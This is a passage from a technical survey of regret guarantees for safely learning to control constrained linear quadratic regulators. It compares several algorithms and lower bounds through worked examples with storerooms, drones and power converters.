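Without limits, the learner's regret is its cost minus the cost of the best linear rule, u(t) = Kx(t), for the true A and B. In 2011 Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori and Csaba Szepesvári showed that regret of order √T is achievable, ignoring logarithmic factors. Their optimistic algorithm picked the system with the lowest achievable cost among those that fitted the data so far, then used the best controller for that system. If the pick was wrong, the real system behaved differently from the prediction, and the new data corrected the estimate. The computation was impractical, and efficient algorithms reached the same rate only several years later.

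Some researchers hoped that regret could grow much more slowly, as a power of log T. Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, proved that this is impossible in general. With d_x state variables and d_u action variables, the best achievable regret is of order √(d_u²d_xT), again up to logarithmic factors. The simple method of certainty equivalence, with small random variations added to the actions, achieves this rate.

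The variations are necessary because the data a good controller produces may not be enough to identify the system. Take a single state variable with x(t+1) = ax(t) + bu(t) + w(t), and suppose the controller always plays u(t) = −0.5x(t). If a = 0.9 and b = 1, the state follows x(t+1) = 0.4x(t) + w(t). If a = 1 and b = 1.2, it follows the same equation, so no amount of data from this controller can distinguish the two systems. Yet with equal penalties on the state and the action, the best gain is about 0.54 for the first system and 0.57 for the second.

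Adding noise of size s to the action separates the two systems, at a cost proportional to s² per round. After t rounds the squared error of the estimates is roughly 1/(ts²). Simchowitz and Foster also show that the excess cost of a controller designed from slightly wrong estimates is at most proportional to the squared error. Over the whole run, and leaving out constants and logarithms, regret is therefore about

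Ts² + 1/s²,

which is smallest at s² = 1/√T and then comes to 2√T.

Ziemann and Sandberg (2022), in *Regret Lower Bounds for Learning Linear Quadratic Gaussian Systems*, derive the lower bound using Fisher information, which measures how strongly the distribution of the data depends on the unknown parameters. They show that a policy with regret R yields at most order R more information than the optimal policy. If the optimal policy yields no information about some combination of parameters that matters for control, then the learner's information about that combination is at most of order R, and the squared error of its estimate is at least of order 1/R. Acting on such an estimate for T rounds adds at least order T/R to the regret, so R must be at least of order T/R, and therefore at least of order √T.

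Their bound also shows that hard-to-control systems are also hard to learn to control, which the rate in T alone does not reflect. Logarithmic regret is still possible in special cases where the data generated by the optimal controller are informative enough.

### What limits at every step change

Even when the model is known, limits generally make the best policy nonlinear, and nobody has an efficient general method for computing it. Researchers therefore usually measure regret against the best linear controller that respects the limits. This comparator is weaker than the safe oracle, and even a linear rule truncated near the limits can outperform it.

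Small errors also raise the cost more when a safety limit rules out the best setting. Suppose the cost of a controller setting g is (g − 1)². Without a limit, the best setting is 1, and missing it by 0.1 raises the cost by only 0.01 because the cost curve is flat at its lowest point. Now suppose that safety requires g to be at most 0.5. The best safe setting is then 0.5, with a cost of 0.25. A controller that is unsure of the limit and stays 0.1 below it has a cost of 0.36, so the same error raises the cost by 0.11. At the limit, the increase is roughly proportional to the error, for small errors, instead of to its square.

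The controller must now also leave a margin for the random variations that help it learn. If they can push the state 0.2 closer to a limit, the rest of the controller has to keep the state 0.2 further from that limit.

Switching between two controllers can be unsafe even if each would have been safe when run from the start. The state depends on past actions, so the first controller may leave the system where the second would break a limit.

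### One model for safety and another for performance

In *Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control*, Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues (2011) guarded against wrong estimates by keeping estimates out of the safety check. Their method builds on model predictive control, in which the controller plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first action and plans again from the new state.

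The controller uses a fixed linear model with a known error bound and a learned model that corrects the fixed one using data. At each step it searches for the action sequence that minimizes the control objective under the learned model, considering only sequences that keep the fixed model within its limits for every error inside the bound. To check this, it calculates how far accumulated errors could carry the real state from the planned one at each step of the plan, and tightens the limits by those distances. The plan must also end in a region from which a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely.

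Safety then does not depend on the quality of the learning. In one experiment, Aswani and colleagues deliberately made the learning algorithm on a quadrotor helicopter unstable, and the controller still kept the helicopter from crashing. In ordinary use, the learned model improved performance. A version that controlled the heating and cooling of a single room used up to 30 per cent less energy than the existing thermostat control on warm days and up to 70 per cent less on cooler days.

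If the data are informative enough, the controller's actions converge to those of a predictive controller that plans with the true dynamics. Aswani and colleagues assume such data and leave open how to plan movements that would guarantee them. They give no convergence rate or regret bound.

Their adaptive controller converges to one that also keeps the original safety margins. This limiting controller uses the true dynamics to calculate costs, but its limits still allow for every model error that seemed possible at the start. A safe oracle does not need those margins. If they force the system to operate at a higher cost, regret against the oracle can grow in proportion to T even after the learned model is perfect. To close the gap, the adaptive controller has to use what it learns to relax its limits.

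### Safe noise and shrinking margins

Dean, Tu and colleagues (2018), in *Safely Learning to Control the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator*, designed a controller that can do this after a period of experiments. They assume every disturbance stays within a known bound and require the limits to hold for every possible sequence of disturbances. The designer starts with rough estimates of A and B and a bound on their errors. Dean and colleagues note that no safety guarantee would be possible without such prior knowledge.

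During the experiment the action is the output of a robustly safe controller plus bounded random noise. The design treats the injected noise as an additional disturbance, so the limits hold despite it. After N rounds, least squares gives new estimates of A and B with an error of at most about

(disturbance size / injected noise size) × √((n + d)/N),

where n and d are the numbers of state and action variables. Constants and logarithms are left out. Halving the injected noise therefore means that the experiment must run about four times as long for the same accuracy.

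The designer then computes a new controller from the better estimates, with smaller margins. The new controller's excess cost has two parts, one proportional to the estimation error and the other caused by the remaining margins. The second part disappears once the best controller for the true system satisfies the limits as tightened by those margins. If that best controller reaches one of the original limits, some of the second part remains as long as there is any estimation error.

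Dean and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a simple model of position and speed. The performance lost to the margins changed abruptly with the model error. At errors of 0.05 or more, no controller could meet the tightened limits used in the analysis, while at 0.03 or less, the best controller that met them was close to optimal.

Their theorem concerns the controller the experiment produces and does not bound regret over a run that includes the experiment. They left that problem to future work, partly because switching controllers during operation raises its own safety questions.

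Li, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Adaptive Learning-based Control for Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulators with Regret Guarantees*, solved it for bounded disturbances. Their controller chooses its actions as a weighted sum of recent disturbances,

u(t) = M₁ŵ(t−1) + M₂ŵ(t−2) + … + M_Hŵ(t−H) + noise,

where ŵ is an estimated disturbance, the difference between the state that the model predicted and the state that followed. In an ordinary linear rule, u = Kx, the gain K affects the state again at every later step, so a limit on the state becomes a complicated condition on K. With the weights M, it becomes a set of linear inequalities, and a standard quadratic program finds the best weights.

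The controller tightens the limits on the state by the sum of four allowances, which cover errors in the estimated model, the injected noise, the influence of disturbances older than H rounds, and changes in the weights. The last allowance makes it possible to switch weights safely if they change slowly. However, the straight path from the old weights to the new ones may leave the safe region, because the old and new estimates can each rule out weights that the other allows. The algorithm therefore moves first to weights that lie in both the old and new safe regions, and then to the new weights.

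The run is divided into episodes, each twice as long as the one before. Each episode begins with a period of injected noise. The controller then updates its estimates, moves to new weights and runs without injected noise until the episode ends. Li and colleagues prove regret of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, against the best safe linear controller that knows the true model.

### Where the exponent 2/3 comes from

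Suppose the controller injects noise of a fixed size for N rounds and then stops. Each noisy round costs roughly a constant amount more than the comparator would pay, so the experiment costs about N. The remaining estimation error is about 1/√N. Near a limit the loss is proportional to the error, so the rest of the run costs about T/√N. The total is

N + T/√N,

and the two terms balance when N = T^(2/3). For a run of a million rounds, that means about 10,000 rounds of noise. A shorter experiment saves less than the larger margins cost afterwards.

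The controller could instead keep injecting weaker noise throughout the run, as it does when there are no limits. With limits, however, noise of size s requires a margin proportional to s, which adds about Ts to the regret instead of Ts². The final estimation error is about 1/(s√T), which adds about √T/s to the regret over the run. The best choice, s = T^(−1/4), gives regret of order T^(3/4). Li and colleagues added the noise-free period to each episode to avoid this worse rate.

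| Exploration | Cost of noise | Cost of model error | Best choice | Order of regret | Value for T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits, noise of size s in every round | Ts² | 1/s² | s = T^(−1/4) | √T | 1,000 |
| Limits, noise of size s in every round | Ts | √T/s | s = T^(−1/4) | T^(3/4) | 31,600 |
| Limits, strong noise for N rounds, then none | N | T/√N | N = T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |

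This calculation explains the regret rate of one kind of algorithm, but it does not prove that every safe learner must incur regret of order T^(2/3). Li and colleagues listed lower bounds among the open questions.

### Choosing the covariance

In April 2026, *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control* (Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh) presented a different algorithm that achieves √T regret in systems with any number of variables. The paper assumes Gaussian disturbances, which are unbounded, so no controller can rule out a violation. Each limit must instead hold at each step with probability at least 1 − δ. The comparator is the best stable linear controller that knows the system and meets the same requirement.

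In an invented example, the temperature of a cold store may be at most 3 degrees above its target, and δ is one per cent. Over a long run, the temperature under a linear controller has a Gaussian distribution centred on the target, so the requirement is met if 2.33 standard deviations are at most 3 degrees. The standard deviation can therefore be at most 1.29 degrees, and the variance at most 1.66.

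The safety requirement has become a limit on a variance, and the other parts of the problem can take the same form. Let v be the variance of the state, q the variance of the action and c the covariance between them. With one state variable and one action, the average cost per round is Qv + Rq, where Q and R are the penalties on the state and the action. In a steady state the variances satisfy

v = a²v + 2abc + b²q + σ²,

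where σ² is the variance of the disturbance. For known a and b, everything is linear in v, c and q. With more variables, these three numbers become blocks of a covariance matrix Σ, and the search for the cheapest safe Σ is a semidefinite program. The controller can read its rule directly from the solution. In the one-variable case, the gain is c/v, and any part of q that this gain does not account for becomes random variation in the action.

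The algorithm starts by injecting noise for a number of rounds of order √T, which gives it initial estimates of A and B. After that, it works in phases. A new phase begins when the determinant of the data matrix V, which adds up the squares and products of all past states and actions, has doubled. There are therefore only about log T phases. At the start of each phase, the algorithm does the following:

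1. It estimates A and B by least squares, leaving out the most recent rounds, about log T of them. The delay means that chance events in those rounds have not influenced the current rule. Seen from the start of the delay, the state then has a Gaussian distribution, and the calculation that turns a probability into a variance remains valid.

2. It solves an optimistic version of the semidefinite program. Because the estimates may be wrong, the steady-state equation need only hold up to an allowance. The allowance is small for combinations of states and actions that are common in the data and large for rare ones. With high probability the true system satisfies the relaxed equation, so the program's lowest cost is no higher than the lowest cost that is truly achievable under the same limits.

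3. It scales the result back towards a controller known to be safe. The optimistic covariance may look safe only because of the allowance. The algorithm therefore mixes it with the covariance of the known controller, and uses the largest share of the optimistic one for which the mixture still meets the limit after a pessimistic correction for model error.

In the cold store, the known safe controller might run the compressor hard and hold the variance at 0.8. The optimistic program proposes a cheaper way of running it, with a variance of 1.66, exactly at the limit. Suppose the pessimistic correction is 0.14 for the cheap covariance and 0.06 for the safe one. A mixture with share φ of the cheap covariance is acceptable if

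1.80φ + 0.86(1 − φ) ≤ 1.66,

which gives φ = 0.85. Once more data have reduced both corrections by a factor of ten, the same calculation gives φ = 0.98. The controller moves towards the cheaper operation as fast as the evidence allows, and it never has to decide once and for all that the cheap operation is safe.

Hutchinson and colleagues call this technique scaled-back optimism and take it from work on stochastic bandits. Optimism alone would find the policies worth learning about but could break the limits, while pure pessimism would stay within the limits but might never try a better policy because too little was known about it.

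Between phases, the controller moves its target covariance toward the new one by a small fraction of the remaining distance each round, of order 1/√T. At 0.1 per cent per round, it would take about 690 rounds to cover half the distance. This slow change lets the system's real covariance keep up with the target. The analysis requires this at every step, because a covariance that is right only on average would not guarantee that the system stays within its limits.

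### How the losses add up to √T

Several contributions to the regret are easy to estimate. The initial noise lasts about √T rounds. The slow transition adds about √T in each phase, and there are few phases. The algorithm also tightens every limit by an amount of order 1/√T, which adds up to √T over the whole run. The optimistic program adds no regret, because its cost is no higher than the benchmark's.

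The loss from scaling back is the important one, because it is the counterpart of the safety margins in the earlier methods. Hutchinson and colleagues bound the share given up in each round by a quantity of order √T × Σ/V, where Σ/V stands for how unfamiliar the current covariance is, given the data. In the one-variable case with Σ equal to 1, V is about √T + t after t further rounds, so the bound is

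√T/(√T + t).

It begins at 1, falls to one half after √T rounds, and ends near 1/√T. Its sum over the run is about √T × log(1 + √T), which is order √T up to a logarithmic factor.

This is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which the loss near a limit was proportional to the error. The controller of Li and colleagues incurs regret during a separate experiment and then works with the resulting error for the rest of the episode. Here the controller learns from normal operation. Using a policy produces data about the states and actions that the policy brings about, and the controller needs accurate estimates only for those. It therefore doesn't have to incur extra regret to make its estimates equally accurate in every direction.

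No algorithm can improve on √T in general, because the problem with very loose limits is practically the same as the problem without limits. The bound can still be large in practice because its constant is polynomial in the number of variables and several other quantities, including 1/ε, where ε is the slack that the known safe controller leaves at the limits. The theorem also holds only for runs longer than a minimum length that depends on the same quantities.

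### Why safe learning is possible here

Hutchinson and colleagues assume that the designer already has a linear controller that stabilises the system and satisfies every limit with some room to spare. Uniform safety requires this to hold under every model in the class. The controller can use the spare room to vary its actions slightly. In a stable regulator, the effect of each variation dies away, unlike the heat in a worn device, so the same room is soon available again. The controller can therefore keep gathering evidence for as long as the run lasts.

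They also assume that the disturbances reach the state from every direction, which keeps the state persistently excited even while the controller is cautious. Li and colleagues make similar assumptions, with bounded disturbances and an initial model class small enough for one known controller to stabilise every system in it. They suggest that if the initial uncertainty is too large for their algorithm but a safe policy is available, the controller can first explore with that policy until the uncertainty is small enough.

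Linear dynamics and a quadratic cost are not enough by themselves, because a linear regulator can still have a constrained input that the controller cannot safely test.

### Safety at each step and over the whole run

The safety guarantee also differs between the T^(2/3) and √T results. Li and colleagues guarantee that the actions always stay within their limits and that, with probability at least 1 − p, the state stays within its limits for the entire run. This is the chance safety defined at the outset, with p as the risk level, except that it requires bounded disturbances. Hutchinson and colleagues instead bound the probability of violating each limit at each step separately.

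If the cold store runs for T = 10,000 rounds and its controller uses the full one per cent violation probability allowed in each round, the expected number of violations is 100, whether or not the violations are independent. If they are independent, the chance of a run with no violations is 0.99^10,000, or about 2 in 10^44.

Temperatures in successive rounds are not independent, so violations tend to cluster. In the extreme case, one run in a hundred could be in violation from beginning to end while all the others were perfectly safe, and the risk per run would be one per cent, the same as the risk per step. The per-step guarantee alone does not rule this out, but fresh disturbances in every round make such extreme clustering implausible in a stable system. If temperatures 20 rounds apart are nearly independent, then checking only every twentieth round gives 500 nearly independent chances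 of a violation. The probability of avoiding a violation in all 500 is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 per cent.

Dividing the permitted risk by the number of rounds turns a per-step guarantee into a guarantee for the whole run, because the probability of any violation is at most the sum of the per-step probabilities. For the cold store with its single limit of 3 degrees, the requirements are as follows.

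| Requirement over 10,000 rounds | Risk allowed at each step | Standard deviations below the limit | Largest standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent at each step | 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 1.29 degrees |
| 1 per cent for the whole run | 1 in 1,000,000 | 4.75 | 0.63 degrees |
| 1/T², or 1 in 100 million, for the whole run | 1 in 10^12 | 7.03 | 0.43 degrees |

The stricter requirements may be impossible to meet. If the disturbance in each round has a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, no controller can keep the temperature's standard deviation below 0.5 degrees, because each disturbance arrives after the controller has acted. Under the third requirement, neither a learner nor an oracle then has a safe Gaussian steady state.

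Even where a safe controller exists, the √T theorem may not guarantee √T regret, because its constant and minimum run length are polynomials in 1/δ. If δ must shrink in proportion to 1/T or faster, both grow with T. Depending on the powers involved, the regret bound may then grow as fast as T, or the run may never be long enough for the theorem to apply. In the analysis of Li and colleagues, the risk p appears inside the square root of a logarithm, so reducing it from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100 million only about doubles the allowance for estimation error.

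The two results also assume different disturbances, so neither simply improves on the other. A designer who can bound the disturbances and needs the whole run to be safe can use the T^(2/3) result. If occasional violations are acceptable, as they may be for comfort in an office building, the √T result applies even when the disturbances are unbounded. The techniques Hutchinson and colleagues use do not carry over directly to robust constraints, so their result does not settle whether √T is achievable in several dimensions when the limits must hold for every possible disturbance.

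## Keeping one variable within limits: the choice of comparator

When only one variable has to stay within limits, a learner can achieve √T regret with a safety guarantee that covers the whole run, even against a stronger comparator than the best safe linear controller, which Li and colleagues and Hutchinson and colleagues used. These results come from two papers on reinforcement learning. Schiffer and Janson (2024), *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, gives a framework for comparing a learner with many kinds of nonlinear controller. In a sequel with the same main title, Schiffer and Janson (2025) proved √T regret against one natural class of these controllers. The published version, Schiffer and Janson (2026), is in the proceedings of L4DC, a conference on learning and control.

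Both papers mention room temperature as an application. Let x(t) be the difference between the room's temperature and its target, and u(t) the amount of heating or cooling. Then

x(t+1) = ax(t) + bu(t) + w(t),

where a and b are unknown and w is a random disturbance with a known distribution and a mean of zero. The cost of a round is qx² + ru², so the controller pays for discomfort and for energy.

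### Limits on the expected next temperature

The controller chooses u(t) before the next disturbance arrives. Schiffer and Janson therefore put the limits on the part of the next temperature that the controller can influence:

D_L ≤ ax(t) + bu(t) ≤ D_U.

The middle term is the expected next temperature, given the current temperature and the chosen action. The target must lie between the limits, so D_L is negative and D_U is positive.

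If no disturbance can exceed w̄ in either direction, this is equivalent to a strict limit on the actual temperature. Suppose a storeroom may be at most 2 degrees too warm or 4 degrees too cold, and disturbances are at most 1 degree. The storeroom is guaranteed to stay within these limits exactly when the controller keeps the expected next temperature between 3 degrees too cold and 1 degree too warm.

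With Gaussian disturbances, no strict limit on the actual temperature can hold with certainty, but limits on the expected temperature can. With a large enough margin, these also give a guarantee for the actual temperature. Schiffer and Janson find the margin by dividing the permitted risk over all rounds, as in the cold store, and over both limits.

For every pair (a, b) in the model class, the learner must keep the expected temperature within its limits throughout the run, except with a probability that shrinks faster than 1/T. This requirement is uniform chance safety for the whole trajectory, applied to the expected temperature. When the disturbances are bounded, it carries over to the actual temperature at the same risk level.

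### How weak a safe linear controller can be

Suppose the storeroom is so well insulated that its temperature stays constant unless something disturbs it, and that u is measured in degrees, so a = b = 1. Each disturbance is +1 or −1 degree with equal probability. (The theorems assume a continuous distribution, but this discrete one allows an exact calculation.) Energy is expensive, and the cost per round is x² + 60u².

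A linear controller sets u = −Kx. For K between 0 and 1, a long series of disturbances in the same direction can push the temperature almost 1/K degrees from the target. The expected next temperature is then almost (1 − K)/K. To keep it at or below 1, K must be at least 0.5. The safe choice with the lowest average cost is K = 0.5, at 21.3 per round. Without limits, the best K would be about 0.12, with an average cost of 8.3.

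The cold limit does not affect this calculation. A linear controller responds equally strongly to warmth and cold, so the nearer limit determines its gain on both sides. Even if the storeroom could safely fall 40 degrees below its target, the best safe linear controller would still use as much energy on cold spells as on warm ones.

Unbounded disturbances make the restriction more severe. Under a linear controller, the expected next temperature is (a − bK)x. Unless a − bK is zero, a large enough x pushes this expected temperature past any limit, and Gaussian disturbances can produce an x of any size. Schiffer and Janson point out that only K = a/b is therefore certain to be safe. This controller cancels the whole deviation in every round, however much control that takes.

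In the storeroom, that means K = 1, which has a cost of 61 per round when the disturbances are Gaussian with variance 1. It remains the only safe linear controller even if the limits allow the expected temperature to vary by 10 degrees either way. The gain of 0.12 would lower the cost to 8.3 and break those limits less than once in ten million rounds, but a comparator that must be safe with certainty cannot use it.

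### Truncated linear controllers

A truncated linear controller uses the linear rule where it is safe and corrects it where it is not. For a room with known a and b, the action is

- −Kx, if D_L ≤ (a − bK)x ≤ D_U;
- (D_U − ax)/b, if (a − bK)x > D_U;
- (D_L − ax)/b, if (a − bK)x < D_L.

The second and third lines bring the expected next temperature exactly to the limit, so every controller of this form is safe. The gain K ranges from (a − 1)/b, which leaves the temperature where it is until a limit applies, to a/b, which returns it to the target in one step.

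If K = 0.2 and the storeroom is 2 degrees too warm, the linear rule would cool it by 0.4 degrees and leave the expected temperature at 1.6, above the limit of 1. The truncated controller cools it by 1 degree instead. If the room is 3 degrees too cold, the linear rule heats it by 0.6 degrees, which brings the expected temperature to −2.4. That is within the limits, so the truncated controller does the same.

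The cost is easiest to calculate for K = 0, where the controller does nothing until the room is 2 degrees too warm or 4 degrees too cold, and then moves it by 1 degree. The expected next temperature moves among −3, −2, −1, 0 and 1, and over a long run it takes each value equally often. Its average square is 3, and the disturbance adds 1, so the average of x² is 4. The controller acts in one round out of five, which adds 60/5 = 12 per round, for a total of 16.

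| Strict limits on the temperature | Best safe linear controller | Truncated controller with K = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 degrees too cold to 2 too warm | 21.3 | 21.7 |
| 4 degrees too cold to 2 too warm | 21.3 | 16.0 |

With symmetric limits, waiting until the last moment is slightly worse than steady linear control. When the cold limit moves out to 4 degrees, only the truncated controller can use the extra room. The best truncated controller has a cost of at most 16, because K = 0 is one of the available gains and already achieves 16.

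A learner with a cost of 21.3 per round over a million rounds has no regret against the best safe linear controller, but its regret against the best truncated controller is at least 5.3 million and grows in proportion to T. For comparison, √T is 1,000. The gap between the two controllers is larger with Gaussian disturbances and limits of 10 degrees, because truncation makes the gain of 0.12 safe and almost never has to change the control input. The truncated controller's cost is then about 8.3 per round, compared with 61 for the safe linear one.

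### The gap that remains below the oracle

The truncated class contains every linear controller that is safe with certainty, so its best member performs at least as well as the best of those controllers. But every controller in the class has a prescribed shape and a single adjustable number, whereas the safe oracle, as Saligrama defines it, can choose any policy that is safe under the true model.

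For example, every truncated linear controller does nothing when the room is exactly at its target. In the storeroom, the warm limit is closer to the target than the cold limit is, so cooling the room slightly might be better even at the target.

Let g be the difference in average cost per round between the best truncated controller and the oracle. Then

regret against the oracle = regret against the truncated class + gT.

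If g is only 0.1, the last term is 100,000 over a million rounds. An algorithm with √T regret against the truncated class would then have linear regret against the oracle. The √T result does not bound g, because g depends on the room and its limits, not on learning.

Schiffer and Janson list as an open problem whether a learner can achieve √T regret, or even T^(2/3), against the best of all safe controllers.

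The comparison also favours the learner a little, because the comparator must be safe with certainty while the learner is allowed a vanishing chance of failure. Schiffer and Janson call this slightly unfair, but a learner facing unbounded noise can never be certain of anything it infers from data. They expect allowing the comparator a similar risk would hardly change its cost.

### Which classes a learner can compete with

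The 2024 paper asks what a class of controllers must be like for a learner to match its best member. It starts from any family of rules and truncates each one so that it respects the limits. One number, K, has to identify each controller in the class, and each controller has to choose its action from the current temperature alone, without randomness. The main result then needs two conditions on costs:

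1. **A slightly wrong model does little harm.** If the learner uses the best controller for an estimate of a and b, its average cost in the real room rises at most in proportion to the estimation error, up to logarithmic factors.
2. **A small disturbance to the temperature does little lasting harm.** If two identical rooms start at slightly different temperatures and receive the same later disturbances, their total costs differ by at most an amount proportional to the initial difference plus the model error. The learner sometimes has to change an action slightly for safety, and this condition limits the later consequences.

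Under these conditions, the learner can achieve T^(2/3) regret for any subgaussian disturbance (one whose extreme values are about as rare as a Gaussian's or rarer). It experiments for about T^(2/3) rounds, as in the earlier calculation for limits and temporary noise, then re-estimates a and b in periods that double in length.

Regret falls to order √T if the disturbances are also large enough that a single one has a fixed chance of carrying the room from its lower limit to a temperature where the upper limit forces a correction. Gaussian disturbances meet this condition when the limits are constant, as do bounded disturbances with a large enough spread.

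The paper leaves open whether any particular class of controllers meets the cost conditions, but the sequel shows that truncated linear controllers do. The second condition is harder to check, because the difference between two rooms with the same disturbances does not always shrink. It can occasionally grow when the controller is designed for slightly wrong values of a and b. Schiffer and Janson show that this happens rarely enough for the difference to die out.

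For this class, the sequel also removes the condition on large disturbances, so the √T bound holds for any subgaussian distribution with a bounded density.

### How a binding limit speeds up learning

Part of the reason is that data collected under a linear controller can lack the information the learner needs. In the earlier example, a learner that always plays u = −0.5x could not distinguish a = 0.9 and b = 1 from a = 1 and b = 1.2, because both give an expected next value of 0.4x.

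With an upper limit of 1 and x = 4, the linear action would leave the expected temperature at 1.6, so a controller designed for a = 0.9 and b = 1 applies −2.6 instead. The expected next temperature is then 3.6 − 2.6 = 1 under that model and 4 − 3.12 = 0.88 under the other. The safety correction now separates the two models, although the controller has added no noise to its actions.

If the limit forces such corrections in a fixed share of rounds, the estimation error falls like 1/√t. Schiffer and Janson call this "free exploration".

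When the limits are loose, corrections are too rare to teach the controller much. But the problem is then almost the same as one without limits, where small estimation errors are cheap. The algorithm in Schiffer and Janson decides which situation it faces:

1. **It experiments for about √T rounds.** It uses a controller known to be safe and adds a small random amount of heating or cooling. This leaves an estimation error of order T^(−1/4).
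2. **It checks whether the limits bind.** When disturbances are bounded, the highest temperature it can meet while staying safe is D_U + w̄. The best linear controller without limits, with gain F, would first break the upper limit at a temperature of D_U/(a − bF). If the first number is larger by more than a small allowance for estimation error, the limit binds. With unbounded disturbances it always does, in this sense.
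3. **If the limits are loose, it uses the best unconstrained controller for its estimates.** It corrects an action only when safety requires it.
4. **If the limits bind, it uses the best truncated controller and keeps learning.** It updates its estimates at the start of each period and doubles the length of the next one. It also adjusts each action, where necessary, to be safe for every model that still fits the data.

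In the storeroom, the highest temperature is 2 degrees above target, and the unconstrained controller would break the limit from about 1.14 degrees, so the limit clearly binds. If the upper limit on the expected temperature were 10 degrees instead, the highest temperature would be 11 degrees and the unconstrained controller would break the limit only from 11.4 degrees, so the algorithm would treat the limits as loose.

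In the binding case, the algorithm picks the model whose best controller removes the smallest share of a deviation in each round, among those that fit the data, rather than using its central estimate. The temperature then drifts to the limit often enough for the informative corrections to continue.

### Why both cases give √T

The two cases reach the same rate in different ways. Ignoring constants and logarithms, if T = 1,000,000 and the limits are loose, the estimation error is about T^(−1/4), or 0.03. The extra cost per round is proportional to the square of this error, about 0.001, which adds up to 1,000, or √T, over the run.

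Safety corrections add a similar amount. In the loose case, the algorithm makes them in at most about 3 per cent of rounds, and each adds about 0.03 to the cost. Over a million rounds, this again comes to about 1,000.

With binding limits, the estimation error falls as 1/√t, to about 0.001 by the end of the run. Near a limit, the extra cost is proportional to the error itself, so the total extra cost is proportional to the sum of 1/√t over the run, which is about 2√T, or 2,000. The limits speed up learning but also increase the extra cost of each error, and regret is of the same order as without them.

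These figures illustrate the rates but are not a guarantee for a million rounds. The proof is asymptotic, and one of its lemmas requires a model error below 1/(log T)^46. An error of T^(−1/4) falls below that only when T has more than 500 digits. A tighter proof might need far fewer rounds, but the current theorem gives no useful bound for a real heating system.

### What the controller must know and be able to do

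The designer needs a range for a, a range for b, and a starting controller that keeps the expected temperature inside its limits by a small margin. Schiffer and Janson argue that this is only slightly more than safe learning requires.

When disturbances are bounded, knowing a and b to within narrow enough ranges is sufficient for safety. Suppose the storeroom's designer knows only that a and b lie between 0.95 and 1.05. The controller can pick any pair of values in this range and use them to try to cancel the whole deviation from the target. The room is never more than 4 degrees from its target, so the worst error in the cancellation is about 0.85 degrees. Both limits on the expected temperature are at least 1 degree from the target, so the controller is safe and has some room left for experiments.

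The theorems do not limit the action u. A real heater has a maximum output, and the correction in the formula may exceed it if the room gets cold enough. Schiffer and Janson expect their results to extend to limited actions if the controller keeps an extra margin, but they have not proved it. The algorithms also require the length of the run to set how long they experiment. For the general framework, they expect that alternating exploration and normal operation over ever longer periods would remove this requirement.

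### More than one variable

With one variable and no limit on the action, the controller can always bring the expected next state back inside the limits. This may be impossible with several variables. For example, a drone's motors change its speed before its position, so after a strong gust there may be no action that brings the expected next position back into the safe region. Schiffer and Janson say there is no clear definition of safety to start from for such systems when disturbances are unbounded.

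Learning is also harder in several dimensions, because a correction at one limit may reveal how the system responds in only one direction. To get the same speed-up, the disturbances would have to push the system against its limits in enough different directions. Schiffer and Janson expect the speed-up in the special case where there are as many actions as state variables, the matrices A and B are invertible and diagonalizable, and the disturbances are large in every direction. They also expect the T^(2/3) result to hold more widely, but they have not proved either extension.

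The algorithm of Hutchinson and colleagues achieves √T regret in several dimensions, but its guarantee covers each step separately and its comparator is linear. When safety must be certain, Gaussian disturbances restrict a linear comparator to a single gain. This one avoids that restriction because it may break a limit with a small probability at each step. It must still respond equally strongly to deviations in either direction, so in the storeroom it could not take advantage of the more distant cold limit.

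## A linear regulator whose constrained input is unknown

The controllers that achieve √T regret are given the limits and can measure the state that must stay within them. Saligrama describes a linear regulator with a quadratic cost in which the controller measures the regulated state perfectly but isn't told which of its two inputs is constrained. Every uniformly safe controller for this system has regret proportional to T.

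Suppose two power converters help balance a small electricity grid. In each round a request arrives for more or less power, and either converter can supply or absorb power. One of them is connected through a damaged cable, which heats up in proportion to the square of the current and can absorb only a limited amount of heat. A noisy meter measures the current in the damaged cable, but nobody knows which converter the cable is connected to.

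### Two inputs and one hidden margin

The request s(t) is +1 or −1, and the controller sees it before acting. It then chooses two inputs, p(t) and q(t), each between −U and U. The state x(t) is the imbalance on the grid. It starts at zero and follows

x(t+1) = ρx(t) + ws(t) − p(t) − q(t),

where w is the size of a request and ρ is the share of the old imbalance that carries over, at least 0 and less than 1. The cost of a round is

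x(t+1)² + λ(p(t)² + q(t)²),

where λ is the weight on the inputs. Let c(t) be the input that passes through the damaged cable. The hidden margin d(t) and the meter reading y(t) are

d(t+1) = d(t) − c(t)² and y(t) = c(t) + ξ(t),

with a known starting margin d₀, a safety limit of d(t) ≥ 0 and Gaussian noise ξ(t) of variance σ². In one model c(t) is q(t), and in the other it is p(t).

The controller knows everything else, including ρ and w. It can therefore predict the next imbalance exactly, and the prediction is the same in both models, so even a perfect record of x contains no evidence about the cable. Only the meter reading depends on which input draws on the margin, and when both inputs are zero, the reading is pure noise.

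Suppose that q draws on the margin. The safe oracle then meets most of each request with p, which is harmless. The learner must allow for the possibility that p draws on the margin, so it commits in the first round where the running sum of p(t)² exceeds d₀. The same argument applies with p and q swapped. The oracle does equally well in both models, so neither is bad in the way that a worn device is.

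### Why the evidence is bounded and the advantage is not

The average reading is q(t) in one model and p(t) in the other, so each reading provides

(q(t) − p(t))²/(2σ²) nats.

Before commitment, the squares of p add up to at most d₀. The squares of q also add up to at most d₀ as long as the run is safe under the true model. Since (q − p)² is never more than 2p² + 2q², the sum of (q(t) − p(t))² is at most 4d₀, and precommitment information is at most

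2d₀/σ² nats.

Runs that break the true model's own limit can add evidence, but at a risk level of 1/T² their contribution vanishes as T grows.

The cost side uses the same two sums. Call the square root of a sequence's sum of squares its length. The requests ws(t) have length w√T, while p and q each have length at most √d₀ in a safe run without commitment. Together they can remove at most 2√d₀ from the length of the requests, so the unmet part, e(t) = ws(t) − p(t) − q(t), has length at least w√T − 2√d₀. But e(t) also equals x(t+1) − ρx(t), so its length is at most 1 + ρ times that of the imbalance. In a long enough run, the squared imbalances therefore add up to at least

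(w√T − 2√d₀)²/(1 + ρ)².

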